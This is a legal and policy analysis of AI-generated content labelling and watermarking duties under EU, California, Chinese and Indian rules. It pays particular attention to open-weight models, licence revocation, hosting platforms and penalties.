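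If the advertising agency did this on its own computers, it would probably be both provider and deployer. The European Commission treats an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use, under its own name, as a provider. The agency would then have to mark the video as well as label it.

A private person who does the same at home is harder to classify. The exemption for private use applies only to deployers, so this person could in theory be a provider. But providers put a system into service "under their own name or trademark", which is an odd way to describe someone starting a program on a home computer. The guidelines do not discuss this case.

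### California after SB 1000

Until 30 September 2026, California's AI Transparency Act covered only producers of systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. That day the state enacted SB 1000, which immediately removed the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The app company is now covered if the public in California can use its app, however few people do.

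It therefore has to provide the Act's hidden disclosure and free checking tool, although it may send users to another company's tool. Providers no longer have to offer customers a visible label. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the bill's author worried that visible labels imply unlabelled content is authentic.

It is less clear whether the developer and the hobbyist are also covered. The Act applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can access in California. The technology blog The Build argued in August, when the bill was a draft, that it would cover anyone who uploaded a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model that someone in Sacramento could download. The definition did not change before the bill passed.

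The wording of the final law, published by CalMatters (2026), supports both sides. It describes hosting sites as offering the "source code or model weights" of a generative system, which suggests that publishing weights can make a system accessible. But a provider that relies on another company's checking tool must make the tool accessible through its own system's user interface. Weights alone have no user interface, so lawmakers may have been thinking of finished products.

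Even if the Act covers the developer, it requires a hidden disclosure only as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The Build points out that nobody can ensure this once users hold the weights. So either the feasibility limit exempts open-weight models, or publishing them in California is illegal.

The first reading is more natural because the limit comes before the whole list of requirements. Under that reading, a developer might still have to act, for example by turning on a watermark in the program it supplies. Until a court decides, the hobbyist cannot easily know whether uploading the weights was lawful.

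The Act does not require the agency to label its video, but another California law might. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill requiring advertisements shown in the state to disclose AI-generated actors, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that the advertising industry opposed the bill as a severe burden on ordinary commercial speech. In the EU, an invented actor would not by itself make a video a deepfake, because the actor resembles no real person.

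### Can a developer revoke an open licence?

The original version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) tried to control modified systems through licences. A provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. If the provider learned that the licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

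This could work between two companies with a negotiated contract, but it fits open licences badly. The copyright permission in the Apache 2.0 licence is explicitly irrevocable, and people generally treat the MIT licence as irrevocable too. If the developer released its model under the MIT licence in 2024, the hobbyist received permission to change and share the weights with no marking condition, and the developer cannot add one to the hobbyist's copy two years later.

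An early draft of SB 1000 kept the duty to revoke a licence and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking lawmakers to change it. They argued that developers can build on open-source code only because they know nobody can withdraw it. They also thought revoking licences was unnecessary, since the Act already covers anyone who modifies a system and offers it to the public. They preferred the approach in the EU's Code of Practice, which asks open-source providers only for a note in the documentation.

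Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected these arguments on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software. He wrote that none of the widely used generative systems are really open source, and that GitHub had not named any that the Act would affect. But the licence problem does not depend on whether a model counts as open source. Mage-Flow's weights are under the MIT licence, which gives users the same permissions whether or not Microsoft published the training data.

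Kühn also pointed out that the MIT licence lets people who redistribute software add terms. A developer could therefore release its next model with an extra condition about marking. This would not help with the 2024 model, because people could keep using and sharing the copies they received without the condition. The new model would also lose the simple terms that attract many users to the MIT licence.

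His argument about the GPL, a licence that requires people to share modified versions on the same terms, is stronger. A user who breaks the GPL loses the permission it gives, so ending an open licence is not a new idea. The GPL also forbids people to distribute software if another legal obligation prevents them from following its terms. However, this clause covers only distribution, while the draft bill also required licensees to stop using the system, even if they never passed it on.

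WITNESS (2026) asked lawmakers to keep the clause, arguing that once a licensee has removed the disclosures, revoking the licence is the only way to stop that licensee from using the system unmarked. WITNESS overlooks GitHub's point that a licensee who offers the modified system to the public now has its own duties. Revocation would matter mostly for licensees who run a modified system privately and share only its output.

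Under the final law, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that the system no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, or does not reply, the provider must tell the Attorney General. The licensee's deadline can therefore fall up to seven days after the provider discovers the change.

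This removes most of the conflict with open licences. A developer that used the MIT licence can send a notice without revoking anything, and the duty to stop then comes from the Act. A copyright licence lets the hobbyist copy and change the weights, but does not exempt them from state law.

The rule will still reach few people who modify open-weight models. Providers do not have to monitor what licensees do, and they rarely know who has downloaded their weights. Lawmakers also left "identifiable" undefined, so it is unclear whether a Hugging Face username is enough. The new duty to inform licensees of their obligations applies when a provider grants the licence, which is too late for people who downloaded the model in 2024.

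The rule probably does not apply in the Lisbon video example, because it covers licensees whose changes make a system stop complying. If the 2024 model never marked its pictures, the hobbyist's fine-tuning removed no marking.

### What China and India ask of platforms

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which four government bodies issued in March 2025, impose duties on AI services, app stores, platforms and users. The app company would have to put a visible label on realistic videos and record in each file's metadata that AI made it. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling materials.

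Chinese platforms must read the metadata of uploaded files and act on what they find:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it tells viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

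The Measures require users to declare AI-generated content when they publish it. They also forbid any person or organisation to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar rule on tools, but it binds only companies that sign.

India's 2026 amendments to its Information Technology rules apply to intermediaries, a legal category that includes social platforms and online services for making synthetic content. The amendments cover audio, images and video that look or sound real, but exclude routine editing. A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata that identifies the service. It must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

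Social platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask users whether the content they upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly lets users break these rules can lose its protection from liability for what they post.

Neither country's rules clearly apply to someone who only publishes weights, because they focus on services. But both can reach content from an unmarked model when someone uploads it. The table shows the duties of each party in the example, along with those of a private person who posts a similar video for fun:

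| Party | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of weights alone | None under Article 50 | Possibly a hidden disclosure, where feasible | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| App company | Mark output and offer detection | Hidden disclosure and checking tool | Visible label and metadata | Visible label and metadata |
| Advertising agency | Label deepfakes | Disclose AI-generated actors | Declare AI content | Declare AI content on large platforms |
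| Private person posting for fun | None under Article 50 | None under the AI Transparency Act | Declare AI content | Declare AI content on large platforms |
| Large social platform | Encouraged to keep marks | Read and show provenance data from 2027 | Check files and label them | Check declarations and label content |

The Chinese and Indian approach works best with honest users. Someone who wants to deceive people can delete the metadata and make a false declaration, leaving the platform to rely on error-prone forensic detection. A platform that is strict to protect itself will also put warnings on more real photographs and videos.

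### Investigations and penalties

Anyone can complain to an EU authority about a missing mark or label, and authorities can investigate on their own initiative. The actor in the Lisbon video, for example, could complain that the agency had not labelled it. Under California's Act, only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, not private individuals (Morgan Lewis, 2026), though the actor might have a claim under another law.

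EU authorities have powers under both the AI Act and Regulation 2019/1020, the general law on product checks. They can demand documents, obtain a product under a cover identity to test it, and order a company to correct or withdraw it. An inspector could therefore install the app as an ordinary customer, generate some videos and check them for marks.

The EU's maximum fine depends heavily on the company's size. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €300 million. If the app company has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000, because the €15 million alternative applies only to larger companies.

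California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for covered providers. If the app company left its videos unmarked for 30 days, it could owe $150,000. For a small company, California's penalty can therefore exceed the EU's maximum within a few weeks. SB 1000 stops earlier lawsuits over conduct that the revised Act allows, such as failing to offer a visible label.

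As of 5 December 2026, neither the EU nor California appears to have penalised anyone for missing marks. This is unsurprising because providers of older systems in the EU have had to mark their output for only three days, and California extended its law to small providers about two months ago.

### Foreign and anonymous providers

A company outside the EU has the same duties as a European one if it offers its system in the EU, and it can also have them if people in the EU use the output. But the European Commission does not think that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should be enough on its own. If the app company were in Brazil and blocked European customers, one person in Lisbon getting around the block would probably not make it responsible. Authorities could still treat the resulting video as non-compliant.

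Foreign agencies cannot as easily argue that they did not expect a European audience. According to the Commission, a deployer that posts a deepfake on the globally accessible internet can foresee that people in the EU will see it. An agency in New York that posted the Lisbon video publicly would therefore have to label it.

Anonymous providers have the same duties, but authorities may not be able to find them. Suppose someone released the app under a false name, from a server outside the EU. Authorities can demand information about who owns a website. If there is a serious risk and no other effective remedy, they can also order websites to remove content and internet companies to restrict access, but it is doubtful whether an image generator poses such a risk merely because it does not mark its output. Even if an app store removed the app, many people who had already installed it could keep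 using it.

### When nobody has to mark or label

A small change to the example can remove every duty under Article 50. Suppose the hobbyist makes the Lisbon video at home, using the fine-tuned weights and a general program, and posts it for fun. The developer published only a model, and the program's maker published software that contains no model. The hobbyist is a private user, and the platform only carries the video. None of them clearly has to mark or label the video, even though it could be identical to the agency's.

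The hobbyist may still have broken other laws, such as those on defamation or privacy. Lawmakers also had good reasons to exempt private users, since few people would want a regulator to check what they make for personal use. But the exemption covers fakes that reach millions of strangers as well as jokes shared with a few friends.

California's Act leaves a similar gap. Even if it covers the developer, the developer cannot add a disclosure to copies people already have. The hobbyist does not have to disclose anything. From January, large platforms will have to look for provenance data, but this video has none.

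The duty may not apply when a business reuses the video, either. If the agency found the hobbyist's video online and put it in an advertisement, the agency would probably not be a deployer, because it had not used an AI system. Article 50 would then not require a label, though consumer protection or advertising law might.

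## Should developers and hosts of open-weight models have to build marking in?

Lawmakers could narrow this gap by making the people who publish open weights, or the websites that host them, responsible for marking. In December 2025, the experts drafting the EU's Code of Practice proposed that publishers of open models put a watermark in the weights, but they had dropped the measure by March 2026. California chose to regulate hosts, and from 1 January 2027 websites there may not knowingly offer generative systems that lack the required disclosures.

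Requiring built-in marking makes the most sense for new image models that companies release. The case is weaker for text models and for hobbyists' fine-tuned versions, and no such requirement would change the copies people already have.

### How a commitment became encouragement

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) included a separate measure for open-weight models. Signatories that released such models would "implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training", to help people who build apps on the models meet their own duties. Other measures would require signatories to add marking to any generative model before putting it on the market and to supply a detector for its output. If other companies could build on the model, signatories would also have to provide forensic detection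 that worked without a mark.

In their glossary, the experts describe the security of marks in open weights as "inherently limited" because the watermarking key has to be distributed with the model, at least implicitly. Someone who downloads marked weights can generate unlimited samples, study the pattern and learn to remove or imitate it.

The measure would also have done little about models already in circulation. It covered marking added during training and did not mention weights that signatories had already released. A company could probably have signed the Code in 2026 and left its 2024 model online unchanged.

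The experts collected written feedback until 23 January 2026 and held five meetings and workshops that month. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 March, removed the open-weight measure and only "encouraged" developers to mark at the level of the model. Its provider section applied to signatories only as providers of AI systems, although model developers could join voluntarily to show that their marking was good enough.

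The chairs said they had made parts of the December draft voluntary because those parts went beyond the AI Act. They did not name the open-weight measure, but it fits that description, since Article 50(2) covers systems and not models. In December, the law firm Cooley had already noted in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the measure seemed inconsistent with the Act's exemptions for open-weight models.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) gave the broader reason that every measure should be technically feasible and proportionate. WITNESS blamed pressure from the open-source community. All three explanations could be true, but the legal one comes from the people who made the change.

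The final Code kept the softer approach. It separates what signatories "will" do from what it encourages and what they "may" do, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The Code only encourages model-level marking, so a signatory that ignores it does not break the Code. Slaughter and May call this a significant change from the "hard obligations" of December, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) also describes the requirements as softened.

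### The case for a duty on developers

WITNESS asked the experts to restore the measure. Its main concern was people who run open-weight models at home. It argued that commercial services would mark their output, while informal users of open models would have no duty at any point in the chain. It added that people who deliberately spread disinformation work this way, and that the rules do nothing to hinder them.

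WITNESS accepts that the technical objections are legitimate and that aggressive fine-tuning or merging can defeat current watermarks. It argues that even imperfect marking creates some friction, and that the response should be better guidance and investment in stronger techniques rather than an exemption for developers.

It also proposed that the original developer add marking during training, that people who fine-tune the model preserve it where feasible, and that hosts make sure the models they distribute keep their existing marking or have it added. In the Lisbon example, the developer would have marked the 2024 weights, the hobbyist would have tried not to erase the mark, and the hosting site would have checked the result.

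This division of work is sensible, but the hobbyist needs a detector to check whether the watermark survived fine-tuning. If the developer gives every hobbyist a detector, people who want to remove the watermark get one too. The wording that WITNESS proposed for the Code restores the December measure, which gives no separate task to fine-tuners or hosts, so it does not deal with this problem.

### The case against

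Google wanted the experts to delete even the encouragement. It argued that Article 50(2) binds only providers of systems, and that the Code exists to help companies meet the duties in Article 50. An explanatory recital says that companies can implement marking in the model, but Google did not think this justified a measure in the Code. WITNESS disagreed about the legal scope but left the detailed argument to others.

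Google has the stronger legal argument, at least against a binding duty. A voluntary code could still invite companies to do more than the law demands. Google's practical objection was that regulators in other countries might treat an optional measure as the expected standard.

Google also argued that marking in the model is less robust than marking by the surrounding system and harms output quality more. It cited no study for this, though some of the experiments described earlier support it. OpenMark, for example, noticeably lowered a model's accuracy when the model worked as an agent. But Google's comparison matters most for hosted services, where the operator can choose the better method. On a home computer, the alternative to a watermark in the weights is a separate marking program, which the user can replace.

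Google's remaining worry was that app makers would rely too heavily on experimental marking by model developers. This could easily happen. The app company in the Lisbon example might have relied on a watermark in the 2024 weights without checking whether it had survived the hobbyist's fine-tuning.

The December draft was meant to prevent this by leaving app makers responsible for their output. It also allowed signatories to use marking from other parties only if those parties assumed responsibility for it. That condition suits open releases poorly, because the MIT licence provides software "as is", without any warranty. An app maker that had signed the Code might therefore have been unable to rely on the watermark the developer was asked to add under the Code.

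Google has its own interests in this measure. The company sells hosted AI services, offers its SynthID watermark to partner companies and releases open-weight models, so it would have been directly subject to the measure. Google signed the final Code even though the experts kept the encouragement in it.

### What open-source groups and developers have said

In May 2026, Jordan Maris, an EU policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, briefly questioned whether open-source models could feasibly implement marking. Maris thought it should be enough, however, that the requirement applied only to models placed on the market. *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines* (Maris, 2026) responds to the Commission's draft guidelines, not to the Code.

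That condition would protect a hobbyist who shares weights for fun. It would protect a company less, because under the AI Act a free release can count as placing a product on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. Microsoft could not have relied on the condition for Mage-Flow just because the download was free.

Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs supported the Code's lighter approach to open-source providers when they lobbied California's lawmakers in June. But they were arguing about licences, so this is only indirect evidence of their views on watermarks in weights.

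The list of signatories is also poor evidence of whether developers would have accepted a requirement to build marking into the model, because they signed after this had become optional. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the provider section, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). They include Black Forest Labs, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, which all release open weights. Hugging Face, Stability AI and Alibaba are not on the list. Hugging Face's absence does not prove that it opposes marking, since it mainly hosts other people's models and the Code has no section for hosts.

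### Durability, ordinary users and small developers

WITNESS and Google agree that current in-weights watermarks are imperfect, but they draw opposite conclusions, partly because Google compares these watermarks with the marking a hosted service can add, while WITNESS compares them with no marking at all. WITNESS's comparison is usually more realistic for open-weight models run on a home computer.

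However, built-in marking would help least against deliberate disinformation, which WITNESS emphasizes most. Someone planning to deceive people can keep using an old model or remove the watermark by fine-tuning.

The measure would help more with content from people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a student uses a new open model at home to make a picture of a shark in a flooded metro station. The student posts it as a joke, and strangers share it without the caption. A fact-checker could still find the watermark, because the student had no reason to remove it and may not have known it was there. Image software could add a similar mark by default, but a watermark in the weights works whichever program the student uses.

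The burden depends heavily on who has to add the watermark. The few extra hours of training it takes are negligible for a company that has trained a language model, but substantial for a hobbyist who may have fine-tuned the model in an evening on a single rented GPU. For image models, marking only the decoder is much quicker.

Adding the watermark may take less work than the other commitments. In their December draft, Bontcheva and colleagues also expected signatories to offer a free detector, test their marking before release and regularly afterwards, train staff and keep compliance documents. These commitments lasted for the life of the model. People still use Stable Diffusion 1.5 four years after its release, and a hobbyist who uploads weights for free is unlikely to maintain a detector for that long. The draft promised simpler compliance for small companies but did not set out a simpler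 version of the open-weight measure.

A reasonable duty would therefore cover companies that release new image models but not hobbyists. It should probably not extend to text models until their watermarks better survive ordinary fine-tuning. Even this narrower duty would require a change to the AI Act, because a voluntary code cannot bind companies that do not sign it.

### California's rule for hosts

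Hosts can't recall old models that people have already downloaded, but unlike developers, they decide which models people can download in the future.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act. A hosting platform is a website or application that offers a system's source code or model weights for download, free or paid. That description fits Hugging Face and Civitai, and probably GitHub.

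The legislature did not define "knowingly". A host clearly knows that a model adds no disclosure if the developer says so on the download page, or if someone reports the problem and the host confirms it. It is less clear what a host knows about models it has never tested. The ban does not require hosts to inspect uploads, and they have a reason not to, because a host that has not inspected a model could argue that it did not know the model adds no disclosure. Prosecutors could answer that a specialist website must know that the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 weights add no disclosure by themselves.

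It is also unclear which systems need disclosures. According to a law-firm summary on LexBlog, the Act's definition of generative systems includes text, but its disclosure rules do not. Read literally, the ban would keep every text model off hosting sites because none of them places disclosures under those rules, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

A more sensible reading is that hosts must keep out systems that lack the disclosures the Act requires of them. Now that SB 1000 has removed the user threshold, these systems could include an image generator with fifty users.

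This reading leaves open whether someone who uploads only weights has to provide disclosures. But if they never had to, the ban would have little effect on the sites it describes, many of which mainly distribute weights.

The ban has no exemption for old models. The same bill exempts older cameras and phones, so lawmakers knew how to exclude older products. A model from 2022 that is still on a hosting site in January 2027 therefore appears to be covered.

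The ban doesn't mention modified models either. It depends on whether the system places disclosures, not on who made or changed it. A host that has checked an original model would have to check each fine-tuned version separately, because fine-tuning may have removed the marking.

Even a developer that had followed the EU's December proposal might not satisfy California's Act, which requires the hidden disclosure to include the date when the system created the content. A watermark fixed during training can identify the model, but it cannot record when someone later makes a particular picture. Only the software that runs the model can add that date. The developer could still argue that a fixed watermark is all that is technically feasible in weights.

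Poor drafting adds to the uncertainty. The 2025 text defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but applies the ban to a "GenAI system hosting platform". A court would probably treat the two terms as the same.

The penalties for hosts are harder to work out, because the clause that counts each day as a separate $5,000 violation leaves them out. A site with 1,000 unmarked models could owe $5 million if each model is a violation, or $5,000 if offering them all is a single violation.

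### Removing, warning or adding software

The safest legal choice for a host is to remove models that do not mark their output. A host could instead block only downloads from California. But removal would not make the models disappear, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. A host can find exact copies by comparing file hashes, but even a slight modification changes the hash. Removal also inconveniences people with good reasons to use old models, such as researchers who want to repeat an experiment or train a forensic detector.

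The main benefit of removing an unmarked model is that some users would switch to a newer, marked one instead of looking for another copy. Others would get the old model from websites with fewer rules and less documentation, where an app maker is less likely to learn that it adds no marks.

A warning notice is cheaper and keeps the model available. A standard line on each download page could state whether the model marks its output, which program adds the mark and where to find the detector. This would help the app company in the Lisbon example. But a notice does not make the system add disclosures, so it would not satisfy California's ban. It could even prove that the host knew about the problem.

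Hosts could also supply marking software with the models. WITNESS suggested that hosts add marking where it is missing. Hosts cannot realistically retrain thousands of other people's models, but they can change the software that many people use to run them. That software could add a watermark and signed metadata, including the date that California requires, to each picture after generating it.

Building marking into the program that runs the model is the only one of these options that could reach copies people already have. If a user updates the program, it can mark pictures from weights that have been on the computer since 2022. For models like Stable Diffusion, the host could also offer a decoder that adds the mark, though users could still avoid both.

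| Option | New downloads | Copies people already have | California's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the model | Users must find another source or another model | No change | Complies |
| Add a warning | Users learn that the model does not mark | No change | Probably does not comply |
| Supply marking software | Marked unless users avoid it | Marked if users update and keep the default | Complies if the software counts as part of the system |

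Hosts would do best to combine notices with marking software that is on by default, and to remove models only where no such software works. Whether this is enough in California depends on whether a court treats the weights and the software as one system. The argument that they are one system is stronger if the host offers them as a single download than if it only links to the software.

Most public evidence of how hosts are preparing for January is indirect. Hugging Face and GitHub have lobbied over other parts of California's law. Hugging Face also controls Diffusers, which already supports optional watermarking, so it could turn marking on by default for many old image models without changing their weights.
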